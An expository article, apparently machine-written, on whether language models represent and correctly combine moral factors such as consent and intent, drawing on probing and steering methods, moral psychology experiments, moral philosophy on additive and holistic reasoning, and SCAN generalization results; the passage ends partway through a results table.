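# Compositional generalization of moral factors in language model representations

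## The question and the concepts it needs

Compositional generalization is the ability to respond correctly to a new combination of familiar parts. Someone who knows pink things and knows elephants can picture a pink elephant without having seen one. Similarly, a new moral case may still depend on familiar considerations, such as who got hurt, who agreed to it and who meant it, and people judge new cases partly by recognising these considerations and putting them together. Research on the compositional generalization of moral factors studies whether language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next) represent such considerations separately, attach them to the right people, and combine them correctly when the combination is new. The work draws on moral philosophy, the theory of machine learning and interpretability, which is the study of what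 neural networks compute internally.

### Four cases

A doctor notices a mole on an adult patient's cheek. She can look at it from across the desk or cut it out, with or without the patient's consent.

| | Patient has consented | Patient has not consented |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor looks at the mole | permissible | permissible |
| Doctor cuts out the mole | permissible | wrong |

Only the intrusion without consent is wrong. The verdicts in the bottom row are about as secure as any in ethics. *Consent and Normativity* reports near-universal agreement, among philosophers and everyone else, that valid consent makes an impermissible act permissible. The verdicts in the top row are a little less obvious, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* uses almost the same example and says that scrutinising a mole from across a desk without asking might not breach the consent requirement.

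The mole example adapts a pair of cases from Earp (2019), *The child's right to bodily integrity*. A stranger who slices your arm without your consent wrongs you, while a surgeon who opens your chest with your consent does not, though she cuts far deeper. Earp points out that the cases also differ in medical need, since you need the surgery but not the slice in the arm. A system that learned from this pair might therefore track medical need and ignore consent. In the mole example, the doctor, patient and cut stay the same across the row, and only consent changes.

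The verdicts also depend on other conditions. Earp allows surgery on an unconscious patient who would have agreed if able, and the Encyclopedia limits its rule to competent adults, substantial interventions and cases where no third party is in severe danger. So the table assumes a patient who is awake, competent and available to be asked, with nobody else at risk. Each of these conditions is another feature that could vary. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, and no set of examples will cover them all evenly.

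Suppose a system learns the verdicts for three of the cells and is then tested on the fourth, the cut without consent. Its training cases include cutting only with consent, and missing consent only where the doctor just looked. The question is what verdict it will give when cutting and missing consent occur together.

The three cells cannot settle this, because all three verdicts are "permissible", which is equally consistent with the correct rule and with a rule that permits everything. A person gets the answer from knowing many other situations in which consent makes an otherwise wrong act permissible. Hurd writes in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* that consent "turns trespasses into dinner parties". Whether a system gets the fourth cell right therefore depends on what else it has learned, and on whether it has stored "consent" in a form that applies to surgery as well as to trespass.

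A *moral factor* is a feature of a situation that bears on its moral assessment, such as harm, consent, fairness or intent. The table has two factors, intrusion and consent, each with two values. A *held-out combination* is a combination of factor values that a researcher uses only for testing. In these terms, compositional generalization means success on held-out combinations whose parts all occurred in training. This restates the definition above, which uses the terms of *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024).

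For large language models, "held-out" means left out of a later step that the researcher controls, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) or fitting a measuring tool to the model's internals. A combination missing from that step may still have appeared in the model's original training text, which almost certainly includes reports of surgery without consent.

### Rules that add and rules that interact

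Write z1 for the first factor (look or cut), z2 for the second (consent or none), and f for how wrong the act is. The *additive rule* gives each factor a fixed contribution, whatever the other factor is:

f(z1, z2) = f1(z1) + f2(z2)

On this rule the absence of consent makes exactly as much difference to a look as to a cut. The table has a different pattern. If "permissible" counts as 0 and "wrong" as 1, taking consent away adds nothing to looking and adds 1 to cutting. An *interaction* is a case of this kind, where the effect of one factor depends on the value of another, and it takes a further term:

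f(z1, z2) = f1(z1) + f2(z2) + f12(z1, z2)

Here f12 can be 1 for the cut without consent and 0 everywhere else, with f1 and f2 both zero. The extra term can fit any set of verdicts on two factors, but it needs a value for each pair, and training supplies none for a held-out pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove a version of this for kernel models, a mathematically simple class that predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to training examples. They show that, for inputs with two components that meet the theory's assumptions, f12 contributes nothing to predictions on pairs left out of training.

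A purely additive score can also produce the verdicts in the table. Suppose cutting contributes 1, missing consent contributes 1, and the system answers "wrong" whenever the total exceeds 1.5. The totals are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the system calls only the last case wrong, as in the table. The additivity shows in how it ranks the permissible cases, since it gives an agreed operation the same score as an uninvited glance. Yes-or-no verdicts on the four cases can't distinguish an additive rule from a non-additive one, so experimenters need graded ratings or access to the system's internals. Whether human moral judgment adds up its factors is a separate dispute.

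### Reading and changing a model's internals

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, called the *activation* for each piece of text. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers, and each activation has 2,048 numbers. A *direction* is a line in the space of these vectors along which a concept varies, so moving an activation one way along the line makes it represent text that involves more of the concept. The idea that concepts have directions is a hypothesis with a good deal of support, and most methods in this field assume it.

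To find a direction, researchers usually train a *linear probe*. They collect texts that contain the concept and matched texts that do not, run the model on both, and fit a simple classifier to the activations. In the version that Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, use, the classifier multiplies each number in the activation e by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant b and squeezes the total into a probability:

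P(e) = sigmoid(w · e + b)

The direction v is the weight vector w rescaled to length 1. In *steering*, the researcher changes the activation e to e + εv while the model runs, where ε sets how much of the direction is added, and observes the effect on the output.

Two dimensions are enough to show what adding directions does. Put the activation for "looks, with consent" at (0, 0). Suppose that cutting moves it by (1, 0) and that missing consent moves it by (0.6, 0.8), both steps of length 1. Then:

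- cut with consent sits at (1, 0)
- look without consent sits at (0.6, 0.8)
- cut without consent sits at the sum, (1.6, 0.8)

A naive probe for cutting would measure how far an activation extends along (1, 0), which is its first number. It correctly gives 1 for the agreed operation, but it also gives 0.6 for the uninvited look, which involves no cutting, because the two directions overlap. A better probe uses the weights (1, −0.75), which correct for the overlap here and give 1 for both cuts and 0 for both looks. However, these weights form a longer vector, 1.25 against 1, so random noise in the activations has an effect a quarter larger than with the naive probe. This effect grows steeply as the directions approach each other. The pair above has a cosine of 0.6, where 1 would mean identical directions. At a cosine of 0.99, the effect of noise would be about seven times as large as with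 the naive probe. *Interference* is the error that results when two active concepts have directions too close to be told apart reliably.

Any probe that takes a weighted sum of these activations will produce an amount for the cutting plus an amount for the missing consent, which is the additive rule. An interaction requires either a third direction that appears only when both factors are present, or a later step that does something other than weigh and sum. Neural networks have many such steps, so evidence that the directions add is not evidence that the verdict adds, or vice versa.

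Unlike the probe, steering can test whether the missing-consent direction affects the model's verdict. Adding the missing-consent step to the agreed operation at (1, 0) moves the activation to (1.6, 0.8), where the operation without consent sits, although the text still says that the patient agreed. If the verdict flips to "wrong", the direction affects it. If the same step also makes the model judge an innocent look to be wrong, the model treats missing consent as bad in itself and has not learned what consent is for.

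### Moral foundations are not moral factors

Much of the available evidence concerns a different set of categories. Moral Foundations Theory, a theory in social psychology, sorts human moral concerns into a few broad domains, which *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* summarises in roughly these terms:

- care: protecting others from suffering
- fairness: justice and equitable treatment
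- loyalty: allegiance to one's group
- authority: respect for hierarchies and rules
- sanctity, or purity: avoiding contamination and degradation

Later versions of moral foundations theory add liberty, which concerns oppression. Some researchers have also explored honour and ownership as candidates. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trains one probe for each of the six foundations, including liberty, reasoning that detection alone is "a low bar" and that a model should also distinguish between kinds of moral content.

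The foundations are categories of concern, while consent and intent are features of a particular act. One of Reblitz-Richardson's test sentences describes a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The sentence sets care against authority but omits whether the patient wanted the drug, which many readers would want to know before judging the nurse. A model could sort every such sentence into the right foundations and still have no usable representation of consent. Results showing that models separate moral themes make it more plausible that they also separate factors, but each factor still needs its own test.

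The values that Jin and colleagues steer are even less closely related to moral factors. They come from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which lists ten guiding aims such as security, achievement and tradition.

### Four ways to get the fourth cell wrong

Suppose a model calls the unconsented operation permissible. At least four different faults could lie behind the same wrong answer.

The model may have failed to detect the factor. Texts often leave consent implicit or indicate it only in a phrase like "before she could object". If the activations are the same with and without that phrase, the model has no information about consent to combine with other factors. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model has detected a factor. When Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write examples of the value "security" without further controls, words like "digital" and "financial" appeared almost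 only in the positive examples, and the classifier learned those contexts along with the value.

Or the model may have attached the factor to the wrong person. Consent is a relation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, one agent consents to another agent's doing something to her, under a certain description. If a patient refuses to be cut and her husband agrees to it, the text contains a cut, a refusal and an agreement. Swapping who refuses and who agrees keeps all three but reverses the verdict. *Binding* means representing which person or act a factor belongs to, as well as that the factor is present. Probes can easily fail to test for it. Reblitz-Richardson's probes average the activations over a whole sentence and are trained on labels that record only which foundation the sentence involves, so they could reach full accuracy on a model with no binding.

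A model can get both of these right and still combine the factors by the wrong rule, adding two fixed amounts when the factors in fact interact. Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory covers only this one of the four faults, because it assumes that the components are intact.

Finally, the model may represent the factor without using it. For example, a probe could detect the patient's refusal in the activations even though the model gives the same verdict whether or not she refused. Direct evidence of this for consent is scarce. The closest finding in Jin and colleagues' work is that steering a model's last five layers tends to make its text less fluent. They assume that these layers still carry information about the value but by then mainly serve to arrange words. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it separately.

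Different experiments identify different faults. A probe tests detection, and swapping the husband with the patient tests binding. Graded ratings across all four cells show the rule for combining the factors, and steering tests whether the verdict depends on what the probe found. The share of correct verdicts alone isn't enough to distinguish these faults.

### Why it matters whether concepts extend

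Some proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on a system's moral concepts remaining reliable in cases unlike any it has encountered. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, suggests finding a system's internal concept of what its designers want it to pursue, finding the process it uses to search for plans, and directing that process at the concept. Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, describes his own similar plan for a hypothetical brain-like AI, which is to locate a concept such as "human flourishing" and manually set it as a very strong desire.

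Byrnes has since grown more pessimistic about the plan. He argues that a concept like flourishing is a loose bundle of associations, and that in an unprecedented situation an action may fit some of them very well and others badly. A person would then think it over and consult their social instincts again, but the AI would have only those associations. Wentworth has a related worry that the chosen target may break down if the system cannot handle changes in its own picture of the world. A commenter on Byrnes's essay disagrees, arguing that models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar scenarios using moral intuitions learned in training. Byrnes partly answers this in a footnote, saying that strange science-fiction cases are not really unfamiliar to a model because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

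Modest versions of such editing already exist. Jin and colleagues report that their steering method made models favour a chosen value more often than the comparison methods did. GPT-4o both wrote and graded the everyday questions used in the test. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) describes "value leakage", in which steering towards one value also shifts others. *Steering Geometry* (2026) points out that success on the steered behaviour alone doesn't show whether a steering direction captures what a value means or relies on a shortcut that produces the right outputs.

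A held-out combination is a much milder kind of novelty than the one Byrnes has in mind, since every part is familiar and only the pairing is new. Researchers can therefore test it today, but a success would leave most of Byrnes's worry unresolved. A failure would be more informative, because if a model's concept of consent breaks down on a familiar intrusion in a new pairing, there is little reason to trust that concept in a world with unfamiliar intrusions.

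## How moral factors combine in human judgment and moral theory

A model's answer on a held-out combination of moral factors can be wrong only if that combination has a right answer. Almost everyone agrees on the verdicts in the mole case, but there is no such agreement for most combinations, so a researcher needs a rule that supplies the answer. Psychologists have studied which rules people follow, and moral philosophers have argued about which rules people should follow. Neither group has settled on one rule, but together they have excluded several that seem plausible at first.

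### Belief, desire and outcome

The most useful experiments vary several factors independently and collect graded ratings of every combination. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) varied whether an agent believed her act would cause harm, whether she wanted it to, and whether harm followed. In one story, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. The versions vary in whether she thinks the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether it does or her partner happens to let go in time.

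That makes eight combinations, and Cushman wrote a story for each one in each of eight settings. Each participant read eight of the 64 stories and answered the same question about each on a seven-point scale. Depending on the participant, the question was how wrong the act was, how permissible it was, or how much blame or punishment the agent deserved. Each question went to 160 people. The table shows the share of the variation in ratings, within a setting, that each factor explained.

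| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The right answer therefore depends on whether the question is about wrongness or blame. Whether the harm occurs has little effect on how wrong people think an attempt was, but it considerably affects how much they blame the agent. A researcher who fits a rule to blame ratings and then tests it on wrongness will find errors that aren't caused by new combinations of factors. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews later work and also concludes that the weight of mental states varies with the type of judgment. It adds that people sometimes infer a bad state of mind from a bad outcome, so one factor can affect how people perceive another.

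Cushman had not expected the effects to be so nearly additive. Attribution theory, an older tradition in psychology, held that people blame an agent only if she both caused harm and meant to. That would be a large interaction. The mole table gives an idea of how large: with the verdicts coded as 0 and 1, the standard breakdown assigns a third of the variation to cutting, a third to missing consent and a third to their interaction. In the experiments behind the table above, the few interactions that reached statistical significance each explained less than 1%. (The same arithmetic is a warning about main effects. They take up two thirds of the variation in the mole table, where neither factor makes an act wrong by itself.)

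The additive pattern weakened in a further experiment, where Cushman changed the third factor to whether the agent caused the harm. Somebody got hurt in every story. When Jenny is not the cause, for instance, her partner lets go of the metal and then picks up a different hot piece. Causation explained 56% of the variation in blame. Belief mattered more when the agent had caused the harm. This interaction explained 5% of the variation in both blame and punishment but did not appear in wrongness ratings.

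A last experiment used a single pair of stories in which an athlete sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly certain that they will kill him. In one version the rival is unharmed, and in the other he dies of an allergy to hazelnuts already in the salad. The unrelated death made people more lenient. Of the 200 people who read each version, 34.5% gave the athlete no prison time when the rival died, against 19.5% when he was unharmed. In a second sample, with 100 people per version, the figures were 45% and 16%. A harm that usually increases punishment can apparently reduce it when the agent didn't cause it. Cushman explains this as a competition between two processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from an act and consider the agent's state of mind. On this account, some people who trace the death to the hazelnuts never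 go on to consider the athlete's state of mind.

Averaging over people can also make judgments look additive when no individual's judgments are. Suppose half the participants blame an agent only when there is both malice and harm, and the other half blame her when there is either. Each person's rule has an interaction, but on a scale from 0 to 1 their average blame is 0 with neither factor, 0.5 with one and 1 with both, which is exactly additive. Cushman's main analysis uses the average rating of each story, so it can't rule out such a mixture. The poppy-seed result makes a mixture more plausible, since people who gave any sentence at all gave similar sentences in both versions. A model that matches average human ratings may therefore be following a rule that no individual follows.

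### Harm and purity

All of Cushman's stories concern harm. Young and Saxe (2011), in *When ignorance is no excuse*, asked whether intent matters as much for purity violations, such as incest and eating taboo foods. In their first experiment, 241 participants each rated the wrongness of one act on a seven-point scale. The act was harming someone (by poison or an allergen), sleeping with a relative, or consuming dog meat or urine. The agent acted either knowingly or unknowingly.

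| | By accident | On purpose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2.05 | 6.68 | 4.63 |
| Incest | 4.24 | 6.03 | 1.79 |
| Taboo food or drink | 5.28 | 6.29 | 1.01 |

Ignorance excuses a poisoner almost entirely but excuses the other two much less. Young and Saxe checked some obvious alternative explanations and found that new participants rated accidental incest and accidental poisoning as about equally upsetting, and the agents as equally ignorant and equally in control. Only 80 people, split across four conditions, answered each question, so these checks could have missed moderate differences. The main result has held up so far. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one 2021 attempt to replicate *When ignorance is no excuse*, which succeeded for four of the experiments.

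Another of Young and Saxe's experiments included failed attempts, so it covers every combination of intent and outcome for each kind of act. The failed attempts can serve as a held-out combination.

| | Neither | Bad outcome only | Bad intent only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2.50 | 3.16 | 6.00 | 6.50 |
| Incest | 2.86 | 4.40 | 4.20 | 6.40 |

For harm, an additive rule fitted to the first three columns predicts 3.16 + 6.00 − 2.50 = 6.66 for the fourth, close to the actual 6.50. For incest, it predicts 5.74, and the actual figure is 6.40. This error is larger, but Young and Saxe found no significant interaction between intent and outcome in either row. A system that learned from the harm row that bad intent adds 3.50, and applied this to incest, would rate a failed attempt at incest 6.36, whereas people rated it 4.20. The groups were small, averaging about 22 people per condition,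 so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. Still, the additive rule predicts ratings fairly well within each kind of act, but badly when the effect of intent is taken from one kind and applied to the other.

A factor's values can also be too coarse. In a final experiment, Young and Saxe compared two kinds of failed attempt. In one, a fire alarm interrupts someone about to sleep with a real sibling. In the other, someone sleeps with a stranger whom they falsely believe to be a sibling. No incest occurs in either case, but people rated the first 5.65 and the second 4.20. The corresponding attempts at harm got nearly equal ratings, 5.85 and 6.00. A yes-or-no "outcome" factor leaves out how close the outcome came to happening, so a system that correctly tracked closeness would look inconsistent to a researcher using that factor.

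### Adding and averaging

Suppose saving a drowning child is worth 10 points and holding a door for someone is worth 2. Anna saves a child, and Ben does both. If people add the values, Ben gets 12 and Anna gets 10. If they average them, Ben gets 6 and is judged worse than Anna because he also held the door. The psychologist Norman Anderson made this contrast central to the study of how people combine information, and argued that they often average. Birnbaum (1972) describes how the averaging theory applies to wrongdoing. A person separately rates the morality of pocketing a tip and of poisoning a dog, then averages the two ratings, which oddly implies that someone who does both is judged less harshly than someone who only poisons the dog.

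That is clearly mistaken as an account of how much wrong somebody has done. It is less strange as an account of how people judge character, where adding a small offence to serious ones may make a person seem less bad overall.

With a weight w for each piece of information and a value s, the averaging rule for two pieces is:

R = (w1·s1 + w2·s2) / (w1 + w2)

If the weights are constant and both pieces of information are always present, the denominator never changes and each piece contributes a fixed amount. The averaging rule is then additive, and no 2 × 2 table can distinguish it from adding. To tell the two rules apart, a researcher has to compare descriptions that include a factor with descriptions that omit it. For example, in addition to "the patient agreed" and "the patient refused," the study needs a version that doesn't mention the patient's wishes.

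The evidence for averaging comes mostly from impressions of people and products. *The Presenter's Paradox* reports seven studies in which presenters included every favourable item they had, although the weaker items lowered evaluators' ratings. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found across four studies that people averaged when they saw one bundle alone and added when they saw two side by side. For example, listing a job at the Railway Credit Union after one at Goldman Sachs hurts a résumé when people judge it by itself. Moral judgments may not follow the same pattern, but it would be careless to treat people's ratings of single acts as comparable to a model's choices between two.

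Averaging with constant weights does not fully explain human judgments either. In studies of how likeable people find someone described by a few adjectives, the effect of one adjective depends on the others. Mellers, Richardson and Birnbaum (1992) discuss a popular explanation, that unfavourable evidence gets more weight. Another possible explanation is that people combine values by a simple rule but use the rating scale unevenly. This is possible because, as Birnbaum (1974) notes, a rating depends on three unknowns: the value of each item, the rule that combines them, and how a person turns the resulting impression into a number. For the adjectives, Mellers and colleagues conclude that proper tests go against this second explanation.

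Rescaling the ratings can remove some interactions. In a table with the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, the factors multiply, but their logarithms add. Other interactions remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the ratings. If people rate the two looks in the mole table equally and the two cuts unequally, no such rescaling will make the table additive, because the looks will stay equal and the cuts unequal. The same holds when the order reverses, as it does in Young and Saxe's first table, where harm is worse than incest on purpose but less bad by accident. The difference between the intentional acts is small and did not appear in every repetition. These are the patterns to look for in a model's graded ratings.

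### Ross and Kagan on weighing

People might combine moral factors in ways they shouldn't, so evidence about how they do it can't settle which rule is correct. In 1930, W. D. Ross proposed several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties, including keeping promises, showing gratitude, repairing wrongs and not harming others. Each duty always counts, but another can outweigh it. If helping an injured stranger means breaking a promise to meet a friend, you should probably help, though the promise still counts against doing so.

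Ross offered no formula for weighing duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) says he believed in principles about prima facie duty but doubted that there are any exceptionless principles about what to do overall. His view is weaker than the additive rule because it specifies whether each factor counts for or against an act, but not how much. Researchers can still test a model against it by adding a broken promise to a story and changing nothing else. The model's rating of the act should never improve.

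Philosophers often try to isolate one factor by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In James Rachels's pair, Smith drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Jones sets out to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Rachels thinks Jones behaved just as badly as Smith and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticizes inferring a general conclusion about a factor from one pair of cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan argues that this inference assumes a morally relevant factor must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This in turn assumes that an act's moral status is a "net balance or sum" of separate contributions. If factors can also multiply each other, or stop each other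 from having any effect, a factor may make no difference in one pair and a great difference in another.

The mole table shows the fallacy without the controversy about killing. Consent changes the verdict in the bottom row but not in the top row. If we applied Rachels's reasoning to the top row alone, we would wrongly conclude that consent is morally irrelevant.

In *The Structure of Normative Ethics* (1992), Kagan says that the interplay of the relevant factors makes an act right or wrong. G. E. Moore made a similar point about value in 1903, arguing that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* illustrates this with a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant loners.

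In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill contrasts Rachels's pair with matched cases of his own, in which killing does seem worse than letting die, and argues that at least one of the intuitions must be mistaken. That follows if both intuitions are about killing in general, but on Kagan's view they could both be right if each is only about its own pair of cases.

Researchers who study language models routinely use contrast cases. They change "she agreed" to "she refused", keep every other word the same, and measure the effect on the verdict or the activations. If the change has no effect in one kind of story, the model may still respond to consent in others, so concluding that it ignores consent would be the additive fallacy. To measure an interaction, researchers have to repeat the change against several different backgrounds.

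### Dancy's holism and two replies

Jonathan Dancy thinks that even the direction of a factor can change. According to his *holism* about reasons, a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason at all in another, or a reason on the opposite side. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, begins with an example about belief. Normally, if something looks red to you, that is a reason to believe it is red. If you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. It is then no reason to believe the thing is red, not even a weak one that the drug outweighs. In the case of action, illegality is usually a reason against doing something, but it can be a reason in favour if the law interferes in private life and you want to protest. Pleasure is a standard moral example. It tends to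 make an act better, but a torturer's enjoyment makes torture worse.

Under the additive rule, a factor's effect can never change direction like this. A rule with an interaction term allows it and can still be definite, as in "Red means red, unless you have taken the drug, in which case it means blue." Holism alone therefore doesn't show that morality does without principles. To support that conclusion, Dancy also suggests that an experienced judge knows a range of ways in which cruelty, for example, can matter, much as a speaker knows the many uses of "and" without deriving them from one core meaning. If he is right, no formula can supply the answers for held-out combinations, and a researcher has to ask competent people about each one.

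His examples also don't show that every consideration changes direction. Holism is a claim about what is possible for any reason, so a holist can accept that some considerations count the same way in every case. For example, pleasure might count for an act in some cases and against it in others, while the intention to hurt someone always counts against it. Cullity's half of Cullity and Holton, *Particularism and Moral Theory*, defends a moderate position on which some considerations vary in direction and others don't.

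One reply to holism appeals to *default reasons*, which count in a certain direction unless something switches them off. Dancy himself came to accept a version of the idea. It fits consent well. A patient's agreement is hardly a reason to operate on her, since she might agree to a pointless operation. What it does is remove a reason against operating. If h is the strength of the objection to an intrusion, and c is 1 with valid consent and 0 without, the objection that remains is:

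f = h × (1 − c)

A default also gives an answer for new combinations, because the objection stands unless the case contains something known to remove it. A system that works this way will be too strict when an excuse is new to it, which is a more predictable error than Dancy's picture would suggest.

The other reply restates the factors to include their conditions. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, notes that most people already accept that principles need sharpening, for example to allow hurting someone in self-defence. In the mole case, "intrusion" becomes "unconsented intrusion", which is present only in the fourth cell, always counts against an act, and does not interact with other factors.

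But this restatement works for any table. If every wrong combination gets its own factor, the verdicts will always add up, although there could then be nearly as many factors as combinations. We therefore learn nothing about morality from this kind of additivity. The interaction also remains, but it moves from the verdict to the detection of the factor, because a system must still combine the cut with the missing consent to work out from the text whether an unconsented intrusion took place.

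Restating the factors also changes what the experiment tests. The other three cells, used for training, include both cutting and missing consent, but no unconsented intrusion. Under the restated factors, the fourth cell therefore contains a part that was absent from training, so success on it no longer counts as compositional generalization, even though the stories and the system's answers are the same. A claim that a model generalizes compositionally is incomplete unless it specifies the factors.

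Sometimes the restatement leads to a testable prediction. English has single words for several conditional wrongs, such as "theft" and "trespass", and perhaps one idea, doing something to people without their consent, covers both of these and surgery without consent. A system could then learn the factor from trespass and apply it to surgery, which researchers can test by training on one and testing on the other. The restatement could also fail because no finite list of conditions is complete. Holton's "principled particularism" holds that a principle explains each moral truth but that no finite set of principles explains them all.

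### Whether it all comes down to harm

Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray take this kind of restatement nearly to its limit. They argue that all moral judgment rests on perceived harm, which they understand as an agent intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim. The more clearly a person sees an act as fitting this pattern, the more immoral they judge it to be. On this view, purity, loyalty and the other moral foundations are different routes to perceiving harm. The final judgment depends only on perceived harm, and intent and other factors influence it by changing how harmful the act seems.

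Pluralists think there are several separate kinds of moral concern. Heiphetz and Young (2014) treat concerns other than harm as moral domains of their own, though they concede that harm can look like the whole of morality at first glance, because it matters across cultures, to both liberals and conservatives, and even to some other primates, while the importance of other concerns varies between groups. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that people tend to justify the prohibition on incest by pointing to possible harm to the child, the family or the siblings themselves, which supports Schein and Gray's harm account. But Young and Saxe cite earlier work in which people kept condemning incest after being assured that no harm occurred, and could not explain why. A defender of the harm account can answer that these people didn't believe the assurance. That may be true, but the answer is useful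 only if researchers measure perceived harm separately from wrongness.

Young and Saxe's results are harder to explain by perceived harm. If people condemn incest because they perceive harm, ignorance should excuse it about as much as it excuses poisoning, but it excuses incest less. A defender of the harm account could use Young and Saxe's suggestion that rules about incest and taboo foods may have developed to protect people from contaminating themselves. Someone who wants to avoid contamination has little reason to care whether it was deliberate. But then the weight of intent depends on who suffers the harm, which is still an interaction, now within the perception of harm.

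## Where sequence models fail on new combinations

Most of what researchers know about how neural networks handle new combinations comes from artificial languages and questions about plain facts. Artificial languages have undisputed right answers because their designers fix the rules in advance, and most questions about plain facts have undisputed answers too.

### SCAN

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Lake and Baroni introduced an artificial language called SCAN. A network receives a command in simplified English and has to translate it into a sequence of actions. There are 13 words and six actions, and a few rules fix the meaning of every command:

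- "jump left" means LTURN JUMP, i.e. turn left and then jump
- "jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP
- "jump around right" means RTURN JUMP, four times over
- "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

The rules allow 20,910 commands, each with one correct translation. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on others. An answer counted as correct only if every action was right. They split the commands into training and test sets in three ways, and ran the last split twice, each time with a different action.

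| Split | Training | Test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random 80% of commands | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | commands that take up to 22 actions | commands that take 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| New primitive, "turn left" | "turn left" alone, plus all commands without it | combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| New primitive, "jump" | "jump" alone, plus all commands without it | combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

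The random split is relatively easy because its test commands can combine phrases seen in training. The full command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" is new, but "jump opposite right" and "walk around right thrice" each occur 83 times in the training commands. The other splits leave systematic gaps in the training data. On the length split, the best network reached only 60.2% accuracy, even when Lake and Baroni forced its answers to have the right length.

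The network did not produce JUMP JUMP for the command "jump twice". Its training data included "jump" by itself, in about a tenth of all trials, as well as "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice", so the data covered both words and the rule for joining them. In the run that Lake and Baroni examined closely, the network got only two combinations with "jump" right. Both were a plain jump followed by a different action, as in "jump and run opposite right".

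"Turn left" did much better, probably because the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left". JUMP occurred only with the bare word. The activations show the effect. The closest training command to "run" was "look", with a cosine of 0.73, while the closest to "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15. The network had learned what "jump" means without learning that it is the same kind of word as "run". (*Adversarial Concept Search*, from 2026, uses the geometry of such representations to predict which SCAN combinations a model will get wrong.)

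Lake and Baroni concede that this may be an unfair test, since nothing in the training commands indicates that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. When they added 8 combinations with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it rose to 88.4%. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, used a different training procedure, with which one of their networks reached 58.2% after a single added combination and 99.6% after 32. Without any added combinations, their best result was only 12.5%.

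Bastings and colleagues also showed that a high score on SCAN can be misleading. They removed the connection that feeds the actions a network has already produced back into it. The altered network still scored 100% on the random split, since it could translate more or less word by word. When they reversed the task, so that the network had to recover the command from the actions, the altered network scored 51.2% and the intact one 99.8%.

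### Familiar words in new pairings

Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, tested networks on new combinations of only familiar words. Every word appeared many times in training, and only certain pairings were missing.

In one version, the training data left out "jump around right" but kept "walk around right", "run around right" and "look around right". The network got 98.4% of the withheld commands right. In another version, the training data left out "around right" with all four verbs but kept "around left" and plain "right". Accuracy fell to 2.5%. Restoring the commands for only one verb brought accuracy on "jump around right" close to perfect. So the network could apply "around right" to a new verb after seeing the phrase with another verb, but it could rarely work out the phrase from "around left" and "right" alone.

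This difference matters for designing moral tests. If a researcher leaves surgery without consent out of the training data but includes trespass, searches and borrowing without consent, the test is like the easy version, because the system has been trained on other intrusions that lack of consent makes wrong. If the researcher leaves out every intrusion without consent, the test is like the hard version. A test that provides only the first three cells of the mole table is harder still, because those cells contain nothing like SCAN's symmetry between left and right to settle the answer.

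The network also learned the pairing gradually. Its accuracy was about 70% with 64 examples of "around right" and peaked with 512 examples. Loula and colleagues think it was accumulating evidence about specific cases rather than learning a general rule. The errors are consistent with this. The network could translate "jump right after walk around right", but when given "walk around right" alone, it turned left once instead of right.

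Failures on longer commands and failures on new pairings may have different causes, but a single score for "compositionality" combines them. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) separated five abilities and tested each one on an artificial language of string operations, in which "echo" repeats the last letter and "repeat" repeats the whole string. It compared a recurrent network, a convolutional network (which combines neighbouring words in small windows) and a Transformer (the design behind most current language models).

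| What the test measures | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test commands | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Systematicity: new pairs of familiar operations | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Productivity: longer commands than in training | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
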